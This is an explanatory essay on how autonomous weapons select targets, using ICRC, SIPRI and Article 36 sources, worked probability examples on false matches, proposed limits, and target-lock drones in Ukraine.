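# Increasing automation in weapon systems and the point at which machines select targets

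## How a weapon comes to strike one object rather than another

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets without human intervention after a person activates it. Selecting a target means determining which particular object or person the weapon will attack, and engaging it means applying force. Activation is the last human act needed before the weapon can strike, such as laying a mine, launching a missile or switching a gun to its automatic mode. The user is the person who activates the weapon or orders its use in a given attack.

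Weapons of this sort have existed for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American policy group ARI, lists the Phalanx gun that defends warships, the Patriot air-defence missile and Harpy-class loitering munitions, which are explosive drones that stay in the air over an area until they detect a target. States have discussed the subject since 2014 in meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, but they still word the definition differently.

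The wording above follows the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of armed conflict. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper first published in October 2025, states that such a weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence. Many use none. A land mine qualifies because a footstep or a wheel sets it off, and nobody decides at that moment that it should explode.

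### The steps of an attack

People or machines must find an object, identify it, decide to attack it, aim, strike and then assess the result. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides this sequence slightly differently for targets that appear at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Sensors first detect something that might be worth attacking. In the "fix" step, staff use more sensors to establish what it is and exactly where it is. They then track it as it moves, and may have to identify it again if they lose it. The decision comes in the "target" step, when staff check the object against the rules of engagement, the law of war and the list of things that forces may not strike, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a suitable weapon and obtain approval. They confirm once more that the object is hostile before the order goes to the weapon's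 operator.

A machine can fly to an area, keep a camera on a moving vehicle, correct the aim, photograph the damage and land, all without choosing the target. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) drew on a dataset of 381 systems, of which at least 154 used autonomy somewhere in targeting. In 50 of the 154, the software only aided a human operator, who decided whether to engage. Another 49 could engage without an operator's direct involvement, and SIPRI could not tell which was true of 31 more. The remaining 24 were almost all unarmed surveillance systems. The figures are old, but they show that a reader told only that a weapon "has autonomy" still knows little about who picks its target.

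Commanders can delegate the choice of target without giving it to a machine. Under Air Force doctrine, they can send up aircraft before anyone has specified a target and give the crew criteria that must be met before they release a weapon. These criteria also describe a target, but a crew member, or a controller in contact with the crew, compares the description with the object in front of them. In an autonomous weapon, sensors and software make that comparison, so human identification and approval have to come earlier, before anyone knows which object the weapon will encounter.

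### One tank, five attacks

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy tank at the edge of a wood. The example and its numbers are invented.

In the simplest attack, a gunner sees a tank through a sight, aims and fires. The gunner has chosen the target, and the shell does not search for one.

A soldier can guide a missile to a tank with a laser. The missile steers itself towards the reflected light, but the soldier keeps the beam on the tank until the missile arrives.

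In the next version, the soldier picks out the tank on a screen, locks the missile onto it and fires. The missile then guides itself to the tank, so the soldier can take cover. Homing missiles generally cannot be recalled after launch. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official whom Lipton (2023) quoted in *The New York Times*, likened them to a police dog sent after a suspect. Like the dog, the missile finds its own way to a target that a person chose.

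In the fourth attack, the tank has driven behind a ridge, out of sight. The commander has a report of its position from a few minutes ago, and sends a missile to search an area 500 metres square for less than a minute and strike any tank it detects there. **The commander is now specifying a description of the target instead of a particular object.** The commander may still have one tank in mind, but the missile has been given only the description, so if a second tank has pulled in beside the first, sensors and software determine which of them it hits.

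In the last version, a drone programmed to attack any tank patrols a district for six hours. The commander need not have a particular tank in mind. The tank it strikes may have been forty kilometres away at launch, and a nearby road that was empty at launch may be full of refugees by the time of the strike.

Real weapons search in both of these ways. The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) describes missiles and torpedoes that users fire into a target area, where on-board sensors select the object to strike, and loitering munitions that search wide areas for long periods.

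*Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, draws a similar line. It separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when", where a person has judged the target will be, from weapons that apply force to a "what". The locked missile doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its seeker determines the exact place of impact as the tank moves, which suggests the second group, but a person has looked at that tank and picked it. The ICRC's position paper excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking onto a target already defined. That seems right when the question is who chose the target. A soldier who misreads the screen and hits the wrong vehicle has made the wrong choice, whereas a missile that drifts onto a neighbouring vehicle has failed to carry out the soldier's choice.

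### How a weapon holds a description

The description has to take a form that a sensor can match. Article 36 calls it a target profile, meaning the set of conditions under which the weapon applies force. A profile always approximates what the user means to attack, and an object that fits the profile but is not an intended target is a false match. Designers can make a profile in roughly three ways.

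**A sensor threshold** is the crudest method. In Article 36's example, an anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150. The anti-personnel mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child or a goat. Most people can walk across the anti-vehicle mine unharmed, but it cannot distinguish a tank from a bus.

**A stored signature** describes the target in more detail. According to SIPRI, target-recognition software has worked the same way since the 1970s, by checking whether sensor data match a template in a stored library. It often recognises tanks by shape and height, submarines by sound, and missiles by speed or radio emissions. A signature can be broad or very narrow. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon tuned to the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, which few other objects would match. The software makes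 more false detections in bad weather or against a cluttered background.

Article 36 considers a broad target profile that matches the heat of vehicle engines in general. Suppose an area holds *T* tanks and *C* civilian vehicles, all with warm engines, and the weapon attacks the first match it meets. If each vehicle is equally likely to come first, the chance of hitting a tank is *T*/(*T* + *C*). With two tanks and six civilian lorries, that is one in four. The weapon would be working as designed, and the user could know the odds only by knowing both what fits the profile and what is in the area.

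**A classifier trained on images** replaces the template with software that has learned from many examples. It might learn distinctions that nobody can easily write down, such as how a tank differs from a school bus. In 2017 SIPRI found machine learning in target recognition only in experimental research; the ICRC's position paper now lists the rapid integration of AI into targeting among current military trends. It is hard to know what the software has learned. SIPRI cites one experiment in which a change invisible to the human eye led image software to label a lion as a library, and another in which software assigned labels, with more than 99 per cent confidence, to pictures that no person could recognise. Both experiments date from the mid-2010s, so they don't give an error rate for a weapon in service today. They do show that a classifier's mistakes need not resemble a person's, which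 can make them harder for a commander to predict than a heat sensor's confusion of a lorry with a tank.

Even with better recognition, a tank would match its target profile after its crew had climbed out and surrendered, or while a family was sheltering behind the hull. SIPRI found only one existing system that could detect a sign of surrender, a South Korean sentry robot, since retired, that could detect raised arms. Robots of this class could recognise a human being but could not tell a civilian from a soldier.

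One proposed remedy is to add profiles of things the weapon must not hit, such as ambulances, so that it does not fire if it detects one. Article 36 argues that this puts the burden on civilians to be recognisable, whereas the law presumes that an object is civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. This is a good objection when users rely on the profiles instead of checking the area. It is weaker when users have already checked, because the added profiles can then only prevent strikes.

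### Loops and levels

Most public discussion sorts weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the "loop", the cycle from sensing to striking. The usual definitions come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). A weapon with a human *in the loop* selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, a weapon can do both by itself while an operator watches and can override it, an arrangement also called supervised operation. With the human *out of the loop*, a weapon does both without any human input or interaction. American policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although people often assume it does.

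Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, wanted a finer scale that accounted for what the person has time to think about. He developed it in *Staying in the loop* (2016) and summarized it, with an assessment of each level, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018).

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
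| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3, where nothing happens until a human approves, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People thinking quickly and automatically settle on one reading of a scene and stop looking for others. They may take a man firing a rifle for a fighter, for example, when he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. Sharkey also cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation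 was wrong, operators who merely approved it were significantly less accurate. The experiment is fair evidence that human approval can fail as a check, but it is weaker support for rejecting every form of approval, since whether approval works presumably depends on how long the operator has and what else is on the screen.

His ideal, Level 1, also requires a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. A shell in flight cannot be called back, so on a strict reading even the gunner in the first tank attack falls short. A commentary in Just Security argues more generally that homing munitions already in wide use cannot meet some proposed standards for human control.

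A deeper problem is that both scales describe how a weapon is used but can be mistaken for rankings of the weapons themselves. The same automatic gun guarding a perimeter can fit any of three descriptions. If an operator must approve each shot, there is a human in the loop. If the operator sets the gun to fire by itself and watches the screen, the human is on the loop. If the operator then leaves it unwatched, the human is out of the loop. SIPRI uses the term "sliding autonomy" for systems that move between such modes, and reports that many defensive systems switch to their autonomous mode only when an incoming missile leaves people no time to respond.

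Even a single use of a weapon can be hard to classify as having a human "on" or "out of" the loop. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, argues that a commander's power to switch off a sentry gun does not put a human on the loop, because the gun still selects and engages targets by itself. It also describes the difference between "on" and "out" as one of degree. Human Rights Watch (2013) had already conceded a similar point when it counted weapons as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was in effect out of the loop.

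Some critics would drop the vocabulary. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the loop suited simple, linear systems and is no longer useful. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2012 that defining levels of autonomy wasted time and money, since people supervise every system to some degree. Dropping the vocabulary goes too far, because any replacement would still have to distinguish a weapon that someone is watching from a mine that someone laid and nobody is watching now. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) offer a better solution, which keeps Sharkey's levels, slightly reworded, but applies them to each use of a weapon, so that the level the law requires depends on the task, the place and how the weapon performs.

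The tank attacks show why the place where a weapon searches also has to be considered. The attacks by the gunner, the soldier with the laser and the soldier with the locked missile all have a human in the loop. If nobody supervises them, the missile that searches 500 metres for under a minute and the drone that roams a district for six hours are both at Sharkey's level 5. But the missile's commander has a recent report of one tank in one place, while the drone's commander is guessing what traffic will pass through the district that afternoon.

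## Why a wider area and a longer search leave the user knowing less

Much of the case for limiting autonomous weapons rests on the claim that the person who activates one does not know exactly what it will hit. In a March 2026 position paper, the ICRC (2026) wrote that the user "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck", nor exactly when or where. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, explains that the user neither knows nor chooses the particular target, time or place because something in the surroundings triggers the weapon. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) makes the same point about planners, who do not stipulate when and where force will fall and leave sensors and stored profiles to carry out their decision.

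By definition, the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike or when. This applies to a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles as well as to a drone that hunts for tanks over a city. The ship's captain does not know which missile the gun will hit or at what second, but this worries hardly anyone because little else near a ship at sea behaves like an incoming missile. The concern therefore depends on how much the user does not know. Boulanin and colleagues describe a distance between the decision and its consequences, since hours, weeks or even months may pass between activation and strike, and the strike may fall anywhere in an area. The longer the time and the larger the area, the less the user can usually foresee, though they add that this depends on the weapon and where it operates.

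How much the user knows about what the weapon will strike depends mostly on three choices: how loosely the profile describes the target, how large an area the weapon searches, and how long it may search. People tend to confuse these because a weapon that searches a large area often searches for a long time too, but each creates a different kind of uncertainty. With a loose profile, the user is unsure what the weapon will treat as a target. With a large area, the user is unsure what else is there that the weapon could mistake for a target. With a long search, what the user knew at activation may no longer be true.

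### A loose profile

A designer can make a profile narrower, but Article 36 points out that a very narrow one may miss real targets whose sensor data do not match it closely enough. A cruder profile misses fewer targets but also takes in more things that the user does not want to hit, so it needs stricter control over where the weapon operates. Two numbers describe this trade-off. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the weapon matches, and the false-match rate is the share of all other objects that it matches.

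Even with a perfect sensor, the user would not always know whether a target was lawful, as with the tank whose crew has surrendered. Boulanin and colleagues contrast warships and incoming missiles, which are military by their nature, with a bridge, which is a military objective only in some circumstances. Software could recognise the bridge every time, and the user would still not know whether it was a lawful target at the moment of the strike. A house presents the same problem once the enemy soldiers inside have moved out.

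### A large area

The calculation with two tanks and six lorries in the previous section assumed that the weapon matched every warm engine. A better sensor matches most tanks and only a few other vehicles. The share of its matches that are real is then

(real targets × detection rate) / (real targets × detection rate + other objects × false-match rate)

In an invented example, an area holds 4 tanks and 40 other vehicles, and the weapon has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-match rate of 2 per cent. On average it matches 3.6 tanks and 0.8 other vehicles, so about 82 per cent of its matches are tanks. If the user widens the area to include the same 4 tanks and 4,000 other vehicles, the weapon still matches an average of 3.6 tanks, but it also matches 80 other vehicles. The share of tanks falls to about 4 per cent, even though the sensor is the same. If the weapon strikes the first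 match it finds, and is equally likely to come across any vehicle first, these shares are roughly its chances of hitting a tank.

| Case | Other vehicles | Detection rate | False-match rate | Share of matches that are tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small area | 40 | 90% | 2% | 82% |
| Small area, looser profile | 40 | 90% | 10% | 47% |
| Small area, tighter profile | 40 | 60% | 0.5% | 92% |
| Large area | 4,000 | 90% | 2% | 4% |
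| Large area, tighter profile | 4,000 | 60% | 0.5% | 11% |

Doctors see the same effect when they screen healthy people for a rare disease, where most positive results are wrong even if the test is good. Patriot air-defence crews faced a version of it in Iraq in 2003, when there were many friendly aircraft and few hostile missiles in the sky. A tighter profile helps, but not nearly enough in the large area. To get back to 82 per cent there, the designer would have to cut the false-match rate from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent without missing any more tanks.

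The result depends on the assumption that the extra ground holds civilian vehicles and no more tanks. If the wider area held 400 tanks instead of 4, the share would still be 82 per cent. The assumption is reasonable when a commander starts from a report of tanks in one place and widens the area from there, since each added kilometre then brings in mostly civilian traffic. It is much less reasonable in open desert or far out at sea, where the added area may hold nothing that the weapon could mistake for a target.

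A large area also makes the odds harder to know. A commander can count 40 vehicles on a drone's video, but the figure of 4,000 for a whole district would be a guess. If the true number could be anything from 1,000 to 8,000, the share of tanks could be anything from 15 per cent down to 2 per cent. Article 36 makes the general point that the wider the area and the longer the operation, the less detailed the commander's information is likely to be.

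The number of vehicles hit by mistake also depends on how many strikes are possible. A weapon with a single warhead can strike only one wrong vehicle. A weapon, or a group of weapons, that could strike every match would on average hit fewer than one of the other vehicles in the small area and 80 in the large one.

### A long search

Suppose a user has checked a patch of ground, seen no civilians and activated a weapon above it. Civilians then arrive at random, at an average rate of 0.5 an hour. The chance that none has arrived after *t* hours is e^(−0.5*t*), where e is about 2.718. The formula comes from dividing the period into many short slices, each with the same small chance of an arrival, and multiplying together the chances that each slice stays empty. As the slices get shorter, the product approaches the formula. The chance that no civilian has arrived is about 99 per cent after one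 minute, 61 per cent after an hour and 5 per cent after six hours.

The user's information begins to go out of date when it is collected, which may be well before activation. If a user relies on a photograph taken two hours ago and then orders a one-minute search, the chance that the ground is still empty is about 36 per cent. In a 2019 statement to the Geneva talks, quoted by Article 36, the ICRC said that planning assumptions have to stay valid until the attack takes place. Boulanin and colleagues count the attack as starting at activation, because from that moment anything in the area that fits the profile is in danger, even if the weapon has not yet detected it. On that view, the user, who has a legal duty to verify targets, has to judge the whole search before activating the weapon.

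Article 36 also distinguishes a weapon's search from its flight. The relevant area and time are those in which the weapon senses and may strike, and these can be much smaller than its range and endurance. A missile that flies for an hour with its seeker off and then searches for thirty seconds cannot mistake anyone for a target during that hour. But its user's information is an hour older when the search begins, unless someone has been watching the area.

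The effects of a wider area and a longer search compound each other. If a hundred times the area brings a hundred times as many arrivals, or 50 an hour, the chance that nobody has arrived falls to about 43 per cent after one minute.

People do not arrive at random. Refugees, for example, travel in columns, so a road can stay empty for five hours and then fill in ten minutes. The formula also ignores anyone who leaves. It suits a user who knows only the average rate of arrival. A user who also knows that a market opens at eight can do much better by ending the search at seven.

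### What trained classifiers add

In practice the two rates, treated as known so far, come from tests. Developers measure a classifier's accuracy on a set of sample images, and the result holds for a battlefield only to the extent that the battlefield resembles the samples. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which draws on a 2018 meeting with independent experts, gives the example of software trained on pictures of cats on chairs. Such software may recognise cats only when they are on chairs, or may label a picture of a chair as a cat. A tank classifier trained on tanks in summer fields could similarly have learned to rely on the fields. Both of its rates might then change in snow or on a street of flats, and nobody would know by how much without testing it there.

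More testing helps only up to a point. Testers cannot try every input and, according to the ICRC, cannot tell what percentage of the possible outputs they have covered. Developers of self-driving cars face this problem with rare events, which may appear only after millions or billions of kilometres of driving. They can simulate more situations than they can drive through, but someone then has to establish that the simulation is accurate.

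Tests can also measure the wrong thing. Article 36 imagines testers who try a heat-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles and then tell commanders that it attacks only armoured vehicles. Those testers would have measured the detection rate but not the false-match rate. If testers estimate a false-match rate of 2 per cent but the true rate in a new place is 10 per cent, the weapon's user in the small area will believe that 82 per cent of matches are tanks when only 47 per cent are.

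The enemy will also try to change the rates. Real objects can fool image software, just as altered pictures can. The ICRC's 2019 report cites researchers who put small stickers on a stop sign and made the software used in self-driving cars read it as a speed limit. In its position paper of October 2025, the ICRC argues that hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. Even ordinary camouflage on the tanks makes it more likely that a vehicle the weapon strikes is civilian. If camouflage halves the detection rate to 45 per cent, the share of matches in the small area that are tanks falls from 82 to 69 per cent.

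A user might tolerate an uncertain error rate if the software showed why it had matched an object. In 2019 the ICRC found that most image-recognition software labelled objects without giving a reason, and that attempts to extract reasons were at an early stage. A commander who knows that a sensor responds to heat can work out that a burning lorry may attract it, and can wait for the fire to go out. Without knowing what the software responds to, the commander has no basis for such a prediction. Software that kept learning after activation would be worse still, since it might apply a profile that the commander had never assessed. Article 36 suggests banning profiles that change during use.

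### Artillery crews do not see whom they hit either

A soldier might answer that this kind of ignorance is normal in war. An artillery crew fires at a map reference several kilometres away without seeing who is there, and the shell may kill a family who took shelter there that morning. If armies are allowed to do that, it seems odd to object to a missile that at least searches for a tank before it strikes.

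The reply rests on Article 36's distinction between a "where and when" and a "what". The intelligence may be faulty or the gun inaccurate, but the staff know which place to check. They can send a drone to look at it, or find out whether anyone lives there. The user of a searching weapon would have to make the same checks on every place the weapon might strike, for as long as it might strike. That is feasible for a square of 500 metres and less than a minute, but not for a whole district and six hours.

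This reply works, but it shows only that artillery users have a narrower question to answer, and some of them don't try to answer it. A crew that shells a square kilometre of town all night has chosen where and when every shell will land, but has very little idea who will die. The user of a missile that searches a small field for thirty seconds, just after a drone has filmed it, knows more. The missile may also find no match and not strike, whereas a shell explodes whoever is there. Article 36 itself lists greater precision and smaller amounts of force among the advantages that armed forces see in such weapons. Boulanin and colleagues call the uncertainty of autonomous weapons "fundamentally different" from the ordinary fog of war, which seems too strong for a short search of a small area. The difference there is one of degree, and it becomes large only as the area and the time grow.

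### Can reliability make up for not knowing the target?

Someone could also argue that a user who does not know which object the weapon will hit still knows enough if the weapon chooses correctly 99 times in 100. Boulanin and colleagues report a similar view from a workshop that SIPRI and the ICRC held in Stockholm in June 2019. Some experts there thought that only technology limits autonomy, so commanders could give a more sophisticated weapon more tasks and would need less control over it during an attack. Other participants thought that the law requires human judgement in each attack, however good the weapon becomes.

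The figure "99 times in 100" describes how a weapon performs in a particular place. In the invented example, the same sensor was right 82 per cent of the time in one area and 4 per cent of the time in another. The ICRC therefore distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in particular circumstances. An anti-personnel mine that always explodes under a certain weight is highly reliable, but the person who lays it does not know who will step on it. A loitering munition may strike a certain type of radar every time it detects one, but its user does not know which radar that will be or whether civilians are nearby.

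The objection is stronger if the user knows both rates and what is in the area, because the user then knows the odds that a match is a real target. If nothing else in the area could match, those odds are good even with a mediocre sensor, which is why guns that shoot down missiles over open water cause so little dispute. But the objection then depends on the main point, that the user has to know what is in the area.

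Perhaps designers could instead make the false-match rate so low that the surroundings hardly mattered. In the large area that meant 0.02 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below that, testers would have to show the weapon about 15,000 non-target vehicles without a single false match, by a standard rule in statistics. Those vehicles would also have to resemble the traffic where the commander plans to use the weapon, in similar light and weather. An army might manage that for a border it has watched for years, but it is hard to see how it could for a town its troops reached last week.

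### The limits that SIPRI and the ICRC proposed in 2020

Armed forces already restrict most of these weapons. According to the ICRC's position paper of October 2025, they generally use them only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians are present. Many of the weapons cannot move, and a person watches almost all of them while they operate. Mines are the main exception. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues drew on such practice to propose limits on a weapon's settings, on where it operates and on how people supervise it.

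Limits on the settings cover the type of target, the narrowness of the profile, the size of the area, the length of the search and the effects of the warhead. They also include a fail-safe, which switches off or destroys the weapon if it malfunctions or leaves its bounds. These limits directly change the quantities in the two calculations. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that the limits alone would be enough in most combat, because settings fixed in advance do not change when a target's status does.

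Armed forces can restrict access to an area to keep other objects away from the weapon, either by declaring a zone closed to civilian ships or aircraft or by putting up fences and warning signs on land. In the small area, turning away 30 of the 40 other vehicles would raise the share of matches that are tanks from 82 to about 95 per cent. Such measures are hardest to apply where people live. They also become less effective over time, because fences fall down and the soldiers who guard them may have to flee. Boulanin and colleagues concede that fences and signs failed to protect civilians from landmines, and that states went on to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. Article 36 also worries that closing off an area makes civilians responsible for staying away.

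Supervision gives the user new information after activation, so a person who watches the area and can stop the weapon does not have to rely on what was true six hours ago. The supervisor needs a current picture, enough time to act and a working link to the weapon, and the enemy may jam that link. Automation bias also weakens supervision, because operators tend to monitor a system less closely the more reliable it seems. Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing formula from Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, under which the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles, plus the number of payloads on them, plus one safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people, and fifty such drones would need 101. An army that buys a swarm to reduce the number of operators it needs is unlikely to assign that many people to it.

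Boulanin and colleagues expect nearly every use to need all three kinds of limit, with stricter limits of one kind where another is weak. For instance, if the enemy can jam the link, the profile should be narrower and the weapon should have a fail-safe. They think weapons aimed at people would probably need human supervision in all circumstances, because a fighter can surrender at any moment, while some weapons aimed at objects might do without it in a few narrow cases.

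Their overall test is whether the user has "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects, but they attach no number of hours or square kilometres to it. The workshop participants worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air, which suggested that no single combination of limits suits every case. That is probably right, but it leaves a commander unable to tell whether 82 per cent counts as reasonable certainty. Article 36 considered numerical caps on how many times a weapon may strike and with how much force, but preferred general principles because any figure might be arbitrary.

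Others have tried to turn such limits into law. Moyes (2019), in *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems*, proposed banning some kinds of sensor-triggered weapon and placing duties on the users of the rest. In a working paper for the Geneva talks that opened on 31 August 2026, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target humans directly and allowing the others to attack only objects that are military by nature. Both proposals restrict what a weapon may search for, but neither would by itself improve the odds in the large area, where the weapon was already searching only for tanks and still matched 80 other vehicles.

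## Target lock on drones in Ukraine: a person picks the object and software follows it

With target lock, a drone pilot marks an object on live video during flight, and software follows it. This is similar to a soldier locking a missile onto one tank, except that the soldier does so before launch. The weapons in the previous section instead search an area for anything that fits a description.

C. J. Chivers described such an attack in *The New York Times* on 31 December 2025, in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Russian jamming had already stopped two Ukrainian attempts to hit a target at Borysivka. A pilot called Lipa made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. One of the drone's cameras showed the eastern side of a building. Lipa's colleague Bober checked the picture, then a digital map, and agreed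 that they had found the target. Lipa flipped a switch and the drone dived without further guidance, continuing even after it lost its signal on the way down.

Lipa and Bober chose which side of which building the drone would strike, just before it dived. Russia builds drones that work the same way. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, cites Russian developers who say that their Tyuvik attack drone strikes by itself after an operator has chosen the target.

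### How the software follows an object

A tracker has to find the same object in each new frame of video. The simplest kind stores the small patch of the picture that the pilot marked. In the next frame, it compares nearby patches with the stored one and takes the closest match as the object's new position. It then updates the stored patch, because the object looks larger and changes shape as the drone approaches. This works on a doorway as well as on a tank, because the method doesn't depend on what the object is. Other trackers use a classifier trained on images to recognise a vehicle and outline it in every frame, which helps when the vehicle turns and no longer resembles the stored patch.

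Some products seem to combine the two. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company. The company's module, now sold as the TFL-1, is a camera and small computer that fits on other makers' drones. The pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline. According to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, the TFL-1 guides the drone for the final 400 to 500 metres and has a separate mode for armoured targets.

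The pilot can sometimes still adjust the drone's course after the lock. With the VGI-9, another widely used system that CSIS describes, the pilot can nudge the drone towards a weaker part of a tank while the link lasts. Without that help, the drone will probably hit the tank, but not a chosen point on it.

### Why jamming made target lock common

Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video from the onboard camera. The video and the controls both depend on radio, and a jammer blocks the signal with noise. Russian units often carry portable jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, according to CSIS. The link therefore tends to fail in the last seconds, when the pilot already has the target on screen. Oleksandr Bornyakov, a Ukrainian deputy minister, said at a forum covered by Janes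 that operators typically select the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, the range in which Russian tactical jammers tend to operate. If the pilot locks on before the link fails, the drone can continue to the target without it.

Jamming is the main cause of lost signals, but hills and buildings also block them as a drone descends. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot whose remarks appear in Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, says steep dives can break the satellite link that some drones use. The video may also lag by two or three seconds. A lorry moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot steering by hand aims at a place the lorry has already left.

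Armies can also counter jamming by running a fibre-optic cable from the pilot to the drone. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable can snag or break, but while it holds, the pilot keeps video and control until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment. Jamming therefore explains why armies wanted an alternative to radio, but it did not force them to let software steer the drone in its last seconds.

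### The hit rates and who reports them

The Fourth Law claims that the TFL-1 module raises hit rates two to five times and adds 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a drone, according to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, from October 2026. The module's price now starts at $150; in early 2025 it was $50 to $100. If the company is right, even the smallest gain at the largest extra cost would give an army twice the hits for 1.2 times the money, so each hit would cost 40 per cent less.

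But The Fourth Law sells the module, and its figures vary. In September 2025 its chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, gave Vlad Litnarovych of UNITED24 Media a range of two to four times. Defence Matters reported a similar claim and noted that nobody had published independent test data. RBC-Ukraine, relaying *Le Monde*, cites test data in which all of the first ten launches hit their targets. That sample is too small to be conclusive, since a drone that hits 74 per cent of the time would hit ten out of ten about once in twenty such trials.

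Bondar's paper reports that guidance of this kind raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. Her figures are the closest thing to an outside check because she does not sell drones, though Nover notes in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that she once advised the Ukrainian government. The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian military organisations and companies, several of which agreed on them, not from counted strikes.

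They also don't show how much the gain differs between pilots. CSIS puts the success rate of highly skilled operators without guidance at 30 to 50 per cent. For them, a rise to 70 or 80 per cent would multiply hits by 1.4 to 2.7, compared with 3.5 to 8 for an ordinary pilot. A seller could therefore honestly report a fivefold gain or less than a doubling, depending on who flew the drones in the comparison. Much of the benefit seems to come from replacing pilot skill. Soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in a day or less, and Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarises the *New York Times* investigation, notes that the new weapons are often less precise than a skilled human pilot.

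Ukraine's government has begun to test the modules itself. In September 2026 its Ministry of Defence described trials of seven companies' systems in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Brave1 is the state's defence innovation cluster. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it after the pilot had let go of the controls. A company passed if its drones hit the vehicle in two of three attempts. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for procurement.

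Three attempts are too few to tell much about any one company's system. If a drone hits with probability *p* each time, independently, its chance of passing is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A drone that hits half the time passes half the time, and one that hits 70 per cent of the time still fails about one test in five. The combined result is more informative, because if all seven systems had hit only half the time, the chance of six or more passing would have been about 6 per cent. Most of them therefore probably hit more often than that. However, the scenario the ministry describes includes no jamming and no second vehicle that the tracker could confuse with the first.

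The ministry also announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of 2026, but it gave no starting number. The rise could simply mean that Ukraine launched ten times as many guided drones, each no better than before. There was room for such an increase, because in 2024 Ukraine produced about two million drones and began buying only 10,000 with AI functions. In September 2025 Azhnyuk forecast that most frontline drones would have such guidance within six to nine months, the newsletter ukrainesarmsmonitor reported. A year later the ministry still wrote that the technology "needs to be scaled up", so the forecast was probably too optimistic.

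### What the pilot knows at the lock and loses after it

The pilot who locks on knows far more than the commanders in the previous section, because the pilot has just looked at the object and its surroundings and the weapon does not search an area. At an assumed speed of 25 metres a second, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. If civilians arrive at the earlier example's rate of one every two hours, the chance that anyone arrives in those 20 seconds is about 0.3 per cent.

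The weak point of target lock is the video the pilot uses to identify the object. Many FPV drones still use analogue video because it is cheap and reliable, despite its poor resolution. Jamming also forces the pilot to identify the object and lock on from further away, where it is harder to make out. A truck at 500 metres looks only a fifth as wide as it does at 100. Vladyslav Plaksin, co-owner of the Ukrainian drone maker PG Robotics, argues in 24 Канал's *Останні 500 метрів війни* that the whole concept is in danger if the operator lacks confidence in the picture before handing over to the software. He adds that the better a target's jammers protect it, the better the link a pilot needs just to see it.

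Target lock lets a drone continue its attack after it loses the link to its operator, when nobody can call the attack off. The drone stays on course even if a soldier raises his hands ten seconds before impact or a family steps out of the building. Without target lock, losing the signal usually meant that the drone crashed and the attack failed.

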